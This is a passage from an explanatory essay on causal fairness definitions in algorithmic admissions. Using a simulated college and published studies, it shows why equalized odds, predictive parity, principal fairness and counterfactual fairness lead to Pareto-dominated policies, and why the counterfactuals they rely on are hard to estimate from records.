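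No rule for this pool, including those in the table, can satisfy every definition. Under equalized odds, the odds that a rejected applicant would have graduated equal the whole group's odds multiplied by (1 − g)/(1 − n). That factor is the same for both groups, but their overall odds differ (128 to 72 and 52 to 48), so predictive parity fails unless the rejected applicants are all would-be graduates or all non-graduates. A committee that sees only group and score can't arrange that with 150 seats. Mishler and colleagues note that any two of equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity conflict in this way except under unrealistic conditions.

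The definitions also give different results for the plain cut-off. It satisfies predictive parity because the rejected applicants in both groups have the same prospects. It violates equalized odds because applicants who would graduate have a 46% chance of admission if they are in the target group and a 75% chance if they are in the comparison group. A college can use predictive parity to check whether it turned away stronger candidates from one group, but equalized odds is more relevant to a capable applicant wondering about their chances.

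The cut-off satisfies even predictive parity only because this pool has just two scores. In the full simulation, where the cut-off is 56, about 49% of rejected comparison applicants would have graduated, compared with about 40% of rejected target applicants, so it fails predictive parity as well.

Nilforoshan and colleagues call predictive parity the least demanding of the causal definitions, but add that a college with few seats may be unable to satisfy it. In the pool of 300, the college needs at least 50 seats. If it admits nobody, 64% of rejected comparison applicants would have graduated if admitted, compared with 52% of rejected target applicants. Closing that gap with the fewest seats means admitting low-scoring target applicants, which raises the graduation rate that the remaining target rejects would have had. With exactly 50 seats, the only rule that satisfies predictive parity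 gives every seat to a low-scoring target applicant and rejects all 150 high scorers.

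## Why the constrained policies lose on both graduation and diversity

Each of the four rules for the pool of 300 fills all 150 seats, so their classes are easy to compare:

| Rule | Expected graduates | Target students | Causal definitions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 120 | 30 | predictive parity |
| Equal rates | 112 | 50 | none of the four tested |
| Best equalized-odds rule | 108 | 48 | equalized odds |
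| Lottery | 90 | 50 | equalized odds, principal fairness, counterfactual fairness |

The equal-rates rule produces more graduates and admits more target students than the best equalized-odds rule. It admits as many target students as the lottery and produces 22 more graduates. A college could beat the lottery on both measures by admitting 60 target applicants (all 30 high scorers and 30 low scorers) and 90 high-scoring comparison applicants, for 108 expected graduates.

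The losses come from admitting low scorers over high scorers from the same group. The equalized-odds rule gives 12 seats to low-scoring comparison applicants while rejecting 30 high scorers from that group. Moving those 12 seats to high scorers would add 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 graduates without changing either group's share of the class. The lottery allows 40 such swaps in the comparison group and 15 in the target group, which together would make up its shortfall of 22 graduates.

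The college can then give up some of the extra graduates to admit more target applicants. After the 12 swaps, the equalized-odds class has 112.8 expected graduates. Replacing a high-scoring comparison applicant with a low-scoring target applicant lowers that number by 0.4, so the college could make 11 replacements and still expect more than 108 graduates, and the class would have 59 target students. A rule that wastes seats within a group therefore usually loses on diversity too, even if the waste directly reduces only graduation.

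### Finding the best policy under each definition

To find the best policy that satisfies a definition, Nilforoshan and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum of unknowns when the constraints are weighted sums too. The unknowns here are the admission chances, one for each combination of group and score. The small pool has four: p and q for high and low scorers in the comparison group, and r and s for those in the target group. For equalized odds, the problem is to maximise

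96p + 32q + 24r + 28s + λ(30r + 70s)

subject to:

- Seats: 120p + 80q + 30r + 70s ≤ 150
- Would-be graduates: (96p + 32q)/128 = (24r + 28s)/52
- Everyone else: (24p + 48q)/72 = (6r + 42s)/48
- All four chances lie between 0 and 1.

The first four terms of the sum count expected graduates, and the last is the bonus for target students. Every full class that satisfies these conditions lies on a straight line between two extremes. One is the best equalized-odds rule in the table, with 108 graduates and 48 target students. The other has 72 graduates and 52 target students, and it gives low scorers a better chance of admission than high scorers in both groups. Along this line, each additional target student means 9 fewer graduates, compared with 0.4 fewer on the Pareto frontier. A committee member would prefer another point on the line to the rule in the table only if they valued one additional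 target student more than nine graduates.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this method works for all five definitions if there are finitely many combinations of features and the college knows the relevant probabilities. Predictive parity needs an extra step, because the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated is a ratio with unknowns in both its numerator and denominator. If the analyst fixes that share at, say, 40% in both groups, the condition becomes a weighted sum again. The analyst solves one program for each possible share and keeps the best answer.

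### The published simulations

Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best policy under each of the five definitions for their 2022 pool of 100,000 applicants, with seats for half of them and λ = ¼. They plotted the number of target students each policy admits against the number of its admitted students who graduate, along with the Pareto frontier. All five policies fall below the frontier, so for each one, some other policy produces more graduates and admits more target students. Under both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the best policy is the admissions lottery.

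Each definition's policy was the best it allowed for a committee with λ = ¼, so the definition might still allow an efficient policy that suits some other committee. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested this possibility in 2023 with a million applicants and seats for a quarter of them. They laid a grid over the possible combinations of target admits and total academic index (the sum of admitted applicants' estimated chances of graduating), then used a linear program to check whether any policy satisfying the definition came close to each grid point. None of the resulting regions of achievable outcomes touches the frontier. For counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the region is only a line segment, made up of lotteries that fill different numbers of seats.

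Enouen and colleagues, who plotted policies for the same admissions model, also report that no policy on the frontier satisfies predictive parity.

Neither of the two main papers tabulates its plotted values, but the equations allow a rough calculation for the 2022 pool:

| Policy | Target students | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 30,800 |
| Best equalized-odds policy | 15,400 | 38,400 |
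| Half of each group, by score | 16,700 | 38,600 |
| Best unconstrained policy at λ = ¼ | 18,000 | 38,100 |

The order is much the same as in the small pool, but the sizes of the losses are very different. Admitting by lot instead of by score produces nearly 8,000 fewer graduates. The best equalized-odds policy produces only about 400 fewer (about 1%) than the frontier policy with the same number of target students. Both policies are strongly Pareto dominated, but a college might reasonably accept a 1% loss to satisfy a definition it believed in.

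The claim that constrained policies lose on both graduation and diversity also has an exception. Under the version of path-specific fairness that leaves the applicant's group label unchanged, the best policy at λ = ¼ admits every target applicant and fills the remaining seats at random. No policy can admit a more diverse class, so this one loses only on graduation.

### More conditions than cut-offs

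These results depend on every efficient policy being a group-specific cut-off policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this with a formula for making many small swaps within a group at once.

Suppose a policy admits some of a group's applicants below a certain level of utility and rejects some above it. Let L be the share of the group that is below the level and admitted, and U the share that is above it and rejected. A new policy multiplies every admission chance below the level by 1 − U, and every rejection chance above it by 1 − L. This moves seats equal to a share L × U of the group from applicants below the level to applicants above it, so the group's total number of seats stays the same. In the lottery for the small pool, 20% of the comparison group are low scorers who get in and 30% are high scorers who don't. The new policy lowers the low scorers' chance of admission from 50% to 35%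 and raises the high scorers' from 50% to 60%. This moves 12 seats, equal to 6% of the group's 200 applicants, and adds 4.8 graduates.

An efficient policy therefore has very little room for adjustment. Because the number of seats already ties the two cut-offs together, a fairness definition can usually impose only one further condition before the college runs out of choices:

| Definition | Fairness conditions in the simulation | Conditions including the seats | Cut-offs available |
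|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Principal fairness | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual fairness | one for each group and score | many | 2 |

Equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of each group's would-be graduates, and the same share of each group's applicants who wouldn't graduate. In the 2022 pool, no pair of cut-offs meets both conditions and fills the seats. With cut-offs of about 58.6 for the comparison group and 51.2 for the target group, the college fills its seats and admits 63% of the would-be graduates in each group, but it admits 28% of the comparison applicants who wouldn't graduate and 31% of the target applicants who wouldn't. With cut-offs of about 58.3 and 51.7, it admits 29% of the applicants who wouldn't graduate in each group, but 64% of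 the would-be graduates in the comparison group and 61% in the target group.

To satisfy the fairness constraints exactly, the college has to stop using a score cut-off for the comparison group. Scores separate applicants who would graduate from those who wouldn't slightly better in that group than in the target group.

### Almost every distribution

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper extends this reasoning beyond the equations of the simulation. It assumes the same agreement among decision makers as the proof about cut-offs, and also that applicants' utilities are spread out smoothly, with no large set of applicants tied at the same value. Under these assumptions, for almost every distribution of features and potential outcomes, every policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds or principal fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. A similar clause covers path-specific fairness when the definition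 compares averages over a few categories of applicant. The stricter version, which compares applicants at every score, is covered by the lottery theorem.

"Almost every" has an exact meaning here. If there are 100 possible combinations of features and outcomes, a distribution is a list of 100 shares that add up to 1. The exceptions to the theorem take up no volume in the set of all such lists, just as a line on a page takes up no area, so a list picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. With continuous scores there are infinitely many combinations and ordinary volume no longer works, so Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalisation that mathematicians developed for such cases.

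The proof has three steps, which they outline for equalized odds:

1. Equal treatment of applicants with one of the two outcomes, together with the number of seats, leaves at most one set of cut-offs that could be both fair and efficient.
2. A slight change to the distribution of applicants with the other outcome moves some of them across a cut-off. This usually breaks the second equality, so the equality can only have held by coincidence.
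3. Since the coincidences are this rare within every such family of small changes, they have no volume overall.

Exceptions to the theorem can be ordinary. If the two groups had identical distributions of scores and prospects, a single cut-off would satisfy equalized odds and be efficient. Small differences between the groups would be enough for the theorem to apply, but the loss would also be small. The theorem can establish that there is a loss for almost every distribution, but a college deciding whether to accept a definition of fairness also needs to know how large the loss is.

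Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend the result to committee members who want more of both graduation and diversity but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. For almost every distribution, the policy such a member likes best violates counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and path-specific fairness. Both papers note that the argument also applies to ordinary equalized odds, which uses recorded outcomes, so the problem arises with or without counterfactuals in the definition.

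### Predictive parity and the wrong end of the curve

The general theorem does not apply to counterfactual predictive parity because this definition adds only one condition. A pair of cut-offs can satisfy that condition and fill the seats, but the pair may or may not be on the Pareto frontier. The pair for demographic parity is on the frontier in the 2022 pool.

The cut-offs for predictive parity are about 53 for the comparison group and 64 for the target group, at which 45% of the rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. A college that cared only about graduation would set its cut-offs at about 55 and 58. Predictive parity therefore makes the college stricter with target applicants than if it placed no value on diversity. The college admits about 4,300 of them instead of roughly 9,000, and it has about 39,100 graduates instead of 39,300.

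The constrained policies lose on both measures because target applicants are less likely to graduate on average, including among those who fall below any given standard. If the college applied the same standard to both groups, rejected comparison applicants would have had a higher graduation rate, if admitted, than rejected target applicants. To equalise these graduation rates, the college has to reject stronger target applicants and accept weaker comparison applicants. It could then increase both graduation and diversity by replacing a comparison applicant just above one cut-off with a target applicant just below the other.

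In Proposition 2, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every policy satisfying predictive parity is strongly dominated when each group's chances of graduating follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They assume that the target group has the lower average and that a parameter controlling how concentrated the chances are is the same for both groups. The 2022 version also placed two technical restrictions on the shape of the curves, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues dropped them in 2023. The simulated chances don't exactly follow beta distributions, but the same reasoning applies to them.

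The pool of 300 avoids this problem only because it has two scores. Admitting the high scorers there is efficient and satisfies predictive parity, even though the target group has the lower average. With more scores, the rejected target applicants would normally include a larger share of very weak candidates.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a similar loss in a medical example, using a synthetic dataset that closely mirrors real hospital records. A programme for patients with complex needs had room for 2% of about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients. When it enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, it reached 758 who did have them, and 205 of all those enrolled were Black. The researchers then required equal false negative rates, so that the same share of high-cost patients in each group is not enrolled. The best policy under this constraint reached 747 high-cost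 patients, and only 113 of all those enrolled were Black.

Black patients in this dataset were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained policy already enrolled a larger share of high-cost Black patients than of high-cost White patients. Equalising these shares meant raising the threshold for Black patients and lowering it for White patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, however, Black patients had lower costs, and the same constraint increased the number of Black patients enrolled. A definition with only one condition can therefore help or harm a disadvantaged group, depending on which group has the higher rate of the predicted outcome.

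### How far the result reaches

The theorems concern exact equality. In the simulation, a fairly small tolerance avoids the problem for equalized odds. Cut-offs of about 58.5 and 51.4 are on the frontier, and the groups' admission rates differ by about 1.5 percentage points both among would-be graduates and among everyone else. For principal fairness, cut-offs of about 58.3 and 51.7 keep all three gaps to about 3 points. The small pool needs a tolerance of about 5 points for equalized odds. An auditor who allowed gaps of this size would accept an efficient policy, so the objection to these two definitions is strongest when they are enforced exactly.

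The assumption that utilities are spread out smoothly also matters. Suppose a committee sorts applicants into a few broad bands and considers everyone in a band equally desirable. If there are too few seats for everyone in the cut-off band, the college can choose among them in any way without losing efficiency. It might use another visible feature that helps predict graduation but that the committee doesn't value for its own sake. These choices give the college more quantities to adjust, which may be enough to satisfy the extra fairness conditions. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that an especially large number of policies can be efficient in such cases, and that these exceptions can survive small changes in the distribution. But ties alone aren't enough, since the pool of 300 has many and its best equalized-odds rule is still dominated.

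Theorem 1 also doesn't cover the simulated college's utility function. It holds the value of each combination of group and score fixed while the distribution of outcomes varies, which suits a committee that values high scores in themselves. The simulated college values scores because they predict graduation, so a change in who graduates also changes the utilities. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the general theorem for such utilities as an open problem, though they expect it to be true. They prove a narrower version for graduation chances that follow beta distributions, where equalized odds leads to dominated policies for almost every choice of the two distributions' four parameters. Together with the simulation, this result makes the conclusion credible for colleges of this kind, but the evidence is weaker than the wording of Theorem 1 might suggest.

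A larger change is to count the graduations that admission causes. Similarly, Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend that the medical programme give priority to the patients whose health would improve most. In their data, a patient's estimated benefit was only weakly correlated with their number of chronic conditions, so enrolling the sickest patients is quite different from enrolling those who would benefit most.

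In the pool of 300, a tenth of the applicants at each score would graduate only if admitted, so every policy that fills the class, including the lottery, causes 15 graduations. In the full simulation, the lottery causes about 4,300 graduations, compared with about 3,900 for the best unconstrained policy at λ = ¼, because selecting by score gives many places to people who would have graduated anyway. A government that wanted more people to have degrees might therefore choose the lottery over the college's preferred policy.

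This doesn't make the lottery efficient. Decision makers who count target students and the graduations that admission causes can still agree on how to rank applicants within each group, and the swap argument then works with expected gain in place of the chance of graduating. But the comparison with the frontier in the published figures matters only to people who want as many students as possible to graduate from that college.

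The assumption that more target students are always better is easier to relax. Someone might want each group to have a proportionate share of the class and see no benefit in exceeding it. That person has no reason to prefer 60 target students to 50 in the small pool, but could still prefer the equal-rates rule to the lottery, because the rule also admits 50 target students and yields 22 more graduates. Swaps within a group don't change the balance between groups, so they appeal to anyone who wants more graduates, whatever their views on diversity.

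Better results on both graduation and diversity don't persuade someone who values a fair procedure for its own sake. If a committee member believes that an applicant's upbringing should never affect the decision, acting on that belief means forgoing 22 additional graduates, and the better results don't prove that this loss is too large.

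## Whether the counterfactuals can be defined and estimated

A committee member who would accept 22 fewer graduates to keep upbringing from affecting any decision needs to know how upbringing affected each applicant. In the simulation, the member can calculate this from the equations. A real college has only its records, and some critics think that no records could be enough to determine this when the groups are races.

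### What it would mean to switch race

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland summed up one view of causes in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a cause has to be something that someone could change, at least in principle, and nobody can change an applicant's race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) recounts that Judea Pearl answered that an intervention needn't be a human action. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides although nobody can move the moon.

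That addresses the practical difficulty but not the ambiguity. It is fairly clear what it would mean for the moon to be in a different place, but much less clear whether an applicant of another race would have had the same parents, family income or neighbourhood, and each answer implies a different amount of opportunity.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagram itself. Such diagrams assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. Suppose a diagram shows that being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. Under this assumption, an analyst could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for every Catholic, and the category "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake, because Mass is part of what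 makes Catholicism the religion it is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but the practice and the category don't exist separately in society.

They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions case. Pearl's diagram has sex causing the choice of department, but they regard the link between men and mathematics as part of what sex means as a social status. The same objection applies to the diagram for the simulated admissions if group means race. Its first arrow separates race from reduced opportunity, but reduced opportunity may be part of what makes a racial group disadvantaged.

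Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would have researchers diagram what a group consists of and then debate which practices wrong its members. That may be the better debate, but it doesn't give a college a test to run on its admissions rule. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask more modestly for a set of principles for spelling out the assumptions that a counterfactual leaves unstated. For the simulated college, the main assumption is that joining the target group would lower any applicant's opportunity by exactly 1.

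### Perceived race and bundles of traits

One way to avoid this problem is to study what the decision maker perceives. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments that change the name on a job application. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) discusses a résumé study in which race-coded names changed how often employers called applicants back, whatever the quality of the résumé. Holland's objection doesn't apply here because a researcher can manipulate a name.

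Changing the name on an application, like changing the group label, tests only how the committee reacts to a file, so the single cut-off of 56 would pass the test. A name may also suggest a neighbourhood or a type of school, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* raises the worry that no firm boundary separates what constitutes race from what an experimenter should hold constant.

Another reply treats race as a bundle of traits, or "sticks", that researchers can study one at a time. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that they can study the whole bundle as well. Membership in a racial category depends on descent, real or presumed, so a person with untypical traits still belongs to it. Researchers can therefore choose between two comparisons:

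- The all-else-equal effect compares decisions on files that differ only in race.
- The within-race effect gives each file the traits common in its own group.

The all-else-equal and within-race effects differ for the past committee for the pool of 300, which favoured the comparison group at every score. It admitted 90% of high-scoring and 30% of low-scoring applicants in the comparison group, but 60% of high-scoring and no low-scoring applicants in the target group. The all-else-equal effect is therefore 30 percentage points at either score. The within-race effect is 48 points, because the committee admitted 66% of the comparison group and 18% of the target group. For the rule that admits only high scorers, the all-else-equal effect is 0 and the within-race effect is 30 points.

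The choice between the within-race effect and the all-else-equal effect can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate under the within-race effect, but found no such preference under the all-else-equal effect.

Leavitt makes a good case that both effects are causal, since both concern how a decision maker would respond to different files. But for a fixed admissions rule, the within-race effect is the gap in admission rates, so an auditor who uses it will be checking demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness requires the score that a particular applicant would have had with another upbringing, and neither effect involves that score.

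### The same records with different counterfactuals

Even if the college settles what switching groups means and knows the correct causal diagram, it can't work out the counterfactual scores from its records.

In the published equations, applicants keep the same exam luck, u_T, when their group changes. Another model could give each applicant a separate luck draw for every level of opportunity, since someone who had gone to a different school might have had different luck in the exam. The two models have the same causal graph. They also produce the same distribution of groups, scores and graduations, because each applicant sits only one exam and so only one draw affects the recorded score.

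They disagree about individuals. The comparison applicant who scored 70 would have scored about 60 in the target group if luck carries over. With fresh luck, the same applicant would have averaged about 53, with a standard deviation of 7. If the target group's cut-off is 50, the first model makes this applicant certain of a place in the other world, and the second gives a 68% chance. A third model could redraw all the random terms:

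| Random terms in the other world | Correlation between the two scores | Same decision in both worlds, with cut-offs of 59 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | 0.994 | 97% |
| Luck redrawn | 0.67 | about 74% |
| All redrawn | 0 | about 50% |

Whether a policy is counterfactually fair can depend on the assumption about luck. In the additive model, the cut-offs of 58 and 50 are counterfactually fair only if luck carries over between the two worlds. If it doesn't, nearly three in ten applicants get different decisions in the two worlds, and only a lottery is counterfactually fair.

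The records do rule out some answers. In the pool of 300, 60% of the comparison group and 30% of the target group score high. If the comparison applicants would have matched the target group's rate had they belonged to it, 60 of the 200 would have scored high. Anywhere from none to all of these 60 could be among the 120 who actually score high, so a high-scoring comparison applicant's chance of also scoring high in the target group is between 0% and 50%. The earlier calculations used 50%, which makes the influence of group as small as the records allow. If only high scorers are admitted, group decides the outcome for at least 90 of the 300 applicants and possibly for as many as 270.

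This kind of reasoning, which gives a range when the data can't give a single number, is called partial identification. The range is enough here, because the plain cut-off violates counterfactual fairness at every value in it, and solving the four fairness equations for any of those values gives the lottery. So the college can't avoid the lottery by saying it doesn't know the counterfactual scores, as long as it accepts that a group moved to the other upbringing would match the other group's actual scores.

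### Hidden common causes and missing applicants

That last condition holds in the simulation because group is independent of the random terms. It fails if something hidden affects both group and opportunity. Suppose that half of the opportunity gap comes from the regions where families live, and that an applicant's region would stay the same if their group changed. The records could be the same as before, but moving to the target group would lower a comparison applicant's score by 4.75 points on average instead of 9, and the applicant with a score of 70 would fall to 65 instead of 60.

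Researchers have developed ways to test how much such causes matter. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), a second paper led by Kilbertus, introduced an early one. It represents a hidden common cause as a correlation between the random terms of different features, such as university grades and an entrance exam. The analyst raises the correlation step by step and measures how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could become. The researchers tried this on law-school records and on data from Britain's National Health Service. Their method covers hidden causes shared by features but not those shared by a feature and group membership, like region in the example above. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds for more kinds of hidden cause and trains predictors to stay fair despite them.

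The choice of whom to study can also introduce hidden causes. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that the usual models treat group membership as if it were assigned at random. This implies that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would have been just like the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied if they had been women, especially in the 1950s.

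In their disability example, someone who applies to law school despite a condition that halves available study time is probably exceptional. But a model with independent random terms predicts that this person would have resembled an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is fair by that model gives them no credit for what they overcame.

In one case, the Adult dataset, Fawkes and colleagues could show that the assumption is false. The dataset, a common test case drawn from US census records, includes women at only 0.475 times the rate of men. But its entry rules are fixed, so any woman in the census who meets them is certain to be included. For the usual kind of model to have the right counterfactuals, the same women would have needed a 1/0.475 chance of inclusion if they had been men, or about 210%, which is impossible. They conclude that no such model is correct for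 this dataset, which Nabi and Shpitser and later Chiappa had used to test path-specific methods. Fawkes and colleagues argue that a predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness under a wrong model of this kind guarantees only demographic parity.

They left race out of the formal analysis because they thought the assumption was even less believable for race. A child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education and neighbourhood.

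### Bounds on a recidivism score

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, applies bounds to COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers used records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. They counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high and reduced every other variable to two values, so that race became African-American or not, and age became over or under 30.

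The researchers began with a standard algorithm that finds which causal diagrams fit the data, and added common-sense restrictions, for example that a criminal charge can't affect someone's age. They then drew thousands of sets of equations that fit both the records and the diagram, calculated the effect of race, age or sex under each, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the answers. They prove that a finite number of values is enough for the hidden variables, such as 17 for a group of four linked yes-or-no variables, although hidden variables could in principle take infinitely many. In a test on 50,000 artificial records, the ranges contained the true effects.

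| Change | Effect on the chance of a high score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| To African-American | direct and indirect | 0, from the diagram |
| To African-American | spurious | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | direct | −0.235 to 0.001 |
| From female to male | direct | 0, from the diagram |
| From female to male | indirect | −0.058 to 0.174 |

The result for race adds little to the raw figures, despite its apparent precision. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely to have a high score. The diagram has no causal route from race to score, so the whole gap has to be spurious and, as the researchers note, COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. Yet in the example that introduces their method, judges treat the same conduct more strictly because of race, which would create a route from race through criminal record to score. If that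 route exists, some of the gap is an indirect effect of race, and COMPAS may fail to satisfy counterfactual fairness.

The researchers argue that a spurious effect should count as unfair when an algorithm produces the score, because the algorithm could be inferring something like a defendant's postcode and penalising people for it. They therefore don't take the result to show that COMPAS is fair.

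The other ranges are too wide to support many conclusions. The indirect effect of sex could be positive or negative. The study's range for the direct effect of age is mostly negative, but a related calculation of that effect, averaged over all defendants, gives a mostly positive range of −0.004 to 0.098. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the records don't show how age affects the score.

### Learning fairness from synthetic data

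FairPFN, which Robertson and colleagues published in 2025, is a neural network that makes fair predictions without needing a causal diagram from the user. To train it, the researchers randomly generated about 1.5 million causal models. Each model produced records in which a two-valued group variable affected other features and an outcome. The researchers then removed every arrow leading out of the group variable, recomputed the outcome, and trained the network to predict this new outcome from the original records. Given a new dataset, the network predicts what the outcomes would be without the influence of group.

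The main test used 600 artificial datasets with known answers. On 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than the one being tested, even though some competing methods had access to the true causal quantities. The remaining average effect of group on the predictions was mostly close to zero. Outliers of up to about 0.2 in either direction occurred mostly in datasets with fewer than 250 records.

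On the law-school and Adult data, the average effect of changing group on the prediction was below 0.01. For individuals, the prediction changed by less than 0.05 in the law-school data and less than 0.2 in Adult. An applicant might well care about a change of 0.2 in an estimated chance of success, even if the average change is close to zero.

The real-data figures also depend on the causal graphs the researchers assumed when calculating the errors. Generali Lince and colleagues also used a causal model to measure their 99% reduction in unfairness on the law-school data. More training cannot show which of the rival luck models is true. Both produce the same records, so FairPFN would make the same predictions for a college in either case. When the records don't settle a question, FairPFN's answer depends on the kinds of causal model the researchers chose to generate. All of those models assume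 that nothing causes group membership, and when Robertson and colleagues violated that assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary predictor that makes no correction.

A user who does have a diagram can avoid estimating counterfactual features. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, set out formal rules for checking a classifier using only the features that group membership does not affect. They report no error rates because their system is a logic, not a statistical method. It would be of no use to the simulated college, where the only feature besides group is the test score, which the rules would discard.

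### Outcomes of rejected applicants

Counterfactual equalized odds and predictive parity don't involve changing anyone's group, so they avoid both the dispute about race and the problem of counterfactual scores. They require only Y(1), whereas principal fairness and counterfactual fairness require "cross-world" quantities, which describe the same person in two situations that can't both happen.

| Definition | What the college needs to know | Whether an experiment could reveal it |
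|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | its own admission rates | no experiment needed |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Y(1) among rejected applicants | yes |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Y(1) among all applicants | yes |
| Principal fairness | Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person | only a range |
| Counterfactual fairness, for each group and score | the same person's score in the other group | no |

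A college could estimate how likely applicants are to graduate if admitted by admitting some at random and seeing who graduates. Otherwise, it observes Y(1), whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, only for the people it admitted, and it probably had reasons for admitting them that its data don't include.

Suppose the past committee for the pool of 300 also read references. It admitted 24 of the 80 low-scoring comparison applicants, and 15 of them (62.5%) graduated. If references are informative, the 56 it rejected were weaker. Since 40% of all low scorers would graduate if admitted, only 17 of those 56 would have graduated, or about 30%. An analyst who assumed the rejected applicants resembled the admitted ones would predict 35 graduates.

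Without any assumptions, the share of the 80 who would graduate could be from 19% to 89%. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding* (Rambachan et al., 2022) narrows such ranges by limiting how far hidden factors could shift the average outcome. If the college assumes that rejected applicants would have done no better than admitted ones, and at most 40 percentage points worse, the range becomes 35% to 63%. This range includes the true value of 40%, but it is too wide to show whether the college satisfies predictive parity.

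Estimation is harder for the low-scoring target applicants because the past committee rejected all 70 of them. The college has no graduation records for anyone like them, so any estimate has to be extrapolated from other applicants. Admitting a few at random would provide the missing evidence but would use some seats.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't be enough for principal fairness. Suppose it showed that 40% of low scorers graduate if admitted and 30% if rejected. The share who graduate only if admitted could be as low as 10%, if everyone who would graduate after a rejection would also graduate if admitted, or as high as 40%, if none of them would. Imai and Jiang's assumption that nobody graduates only if rejected would fix the share at 10%. An experiment could contradict that assumption by showing a lower graduation rate among the admitted, but it could not confirm it.

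## How the simulation compares with real applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues chose the constants in their equations for illustration and didn't fit them to any college's records. Coaching may raise real scores less than simulated ones, and a real test may predict graduation better or worse than the simulated test does. A real college may also lose more or less than the simulated one when it stops ranking applicants by score.

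### Coaching and second attempts

In the simulation, the comparison group's extra coaching adds about 4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations of the whole pool's scores. Real students also differ in how much coaching they get. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites earlier research finding that 8% of lower-income students use a test preparation service, compared with 78% of high-income students. These figures don't measure how many points the service adds. Families who pay for it often have better schools too, so comparing coached with uncoached students would mix the effects of coaching and schooling, which the simulation keeps separate.

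Retaking the test is easier to study. In *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020) compared students who scored just below a multiple of 100 with students who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike except that the first is more likely to retake the test, so later differences between them reflect retaking. In a 2018 draft, Goodman and colleagues estimated that one retake raises the score colleges consider by 0.3 standard deviations. The Daily Trojan's *Encourage all high schoolers to retake the SAT* gives the increase as roughly 90 points, from data on more than 10 million students.

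The match with the simulated 0.3 is misleading, though, because the simulated figure is an average difference between groups, while the real one is the gain for a person who retakes the test. About half of all test takers retake it, and low-income and minority students do so less often. If the retake rate were 20 percentage points higher in the comparison group, retaking would add only 0.06 standard deviations to the gap, less than one simulated point.

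A retake can raise a student's score without making them better prepared for college. If every simulated applicant took the test twice, with the same preparation but independent luck each time, and the college counted only the better score, the average would rise by 7/√π, or about 3.9 points. That is again about 0.3 standard deviations, so luck alone could produce a gain as large as the one Goodman and colleagues measured. Real students may also learn something between attempts.

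In the published version, Goodman and colleagues estimate that equal retake rates could close up to 10% of the income gap and 7% of the racial gap in enrolment at four-year colleges. In the simulation, equal coaching would close nearly half of the gap in admission rates under the single cut-off of 56. The comparison is loose because the outcomes differ and retaking is only one of the advantages that money can buy, but it suggests that the test itself may account for too much of the gap in the simulation.

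A weaker coaching effect wouldn't make exact path-specific fairness easier to satisfy, so the college would give up just as much to remove a smaller unfairness.

### Equal scores and later results

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) matched admissions records with first-year grades at several of the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. The students started between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020. Among students of the same race and social background, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had a grade average 0.43 points higher, on a 4-point scale, than those with 1200. A comparable difference in high school grades, between averages of 4.0 and 3.2, predicted a gap of less than 0.1 points in first-year grades.

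Friedman and colleagues also checked whether students with the same score earn similar grades regardless of background. Students from less advantaged high schools earned about the same grades as other students with the same score, or if anything slightly lower ones. Underrepresented minorities also did slightly worse than other students with the same score. The researchers reason that if coaching had inflated richer students' scores, poorer students with the same scores would be better prepared and would earn higher grades.

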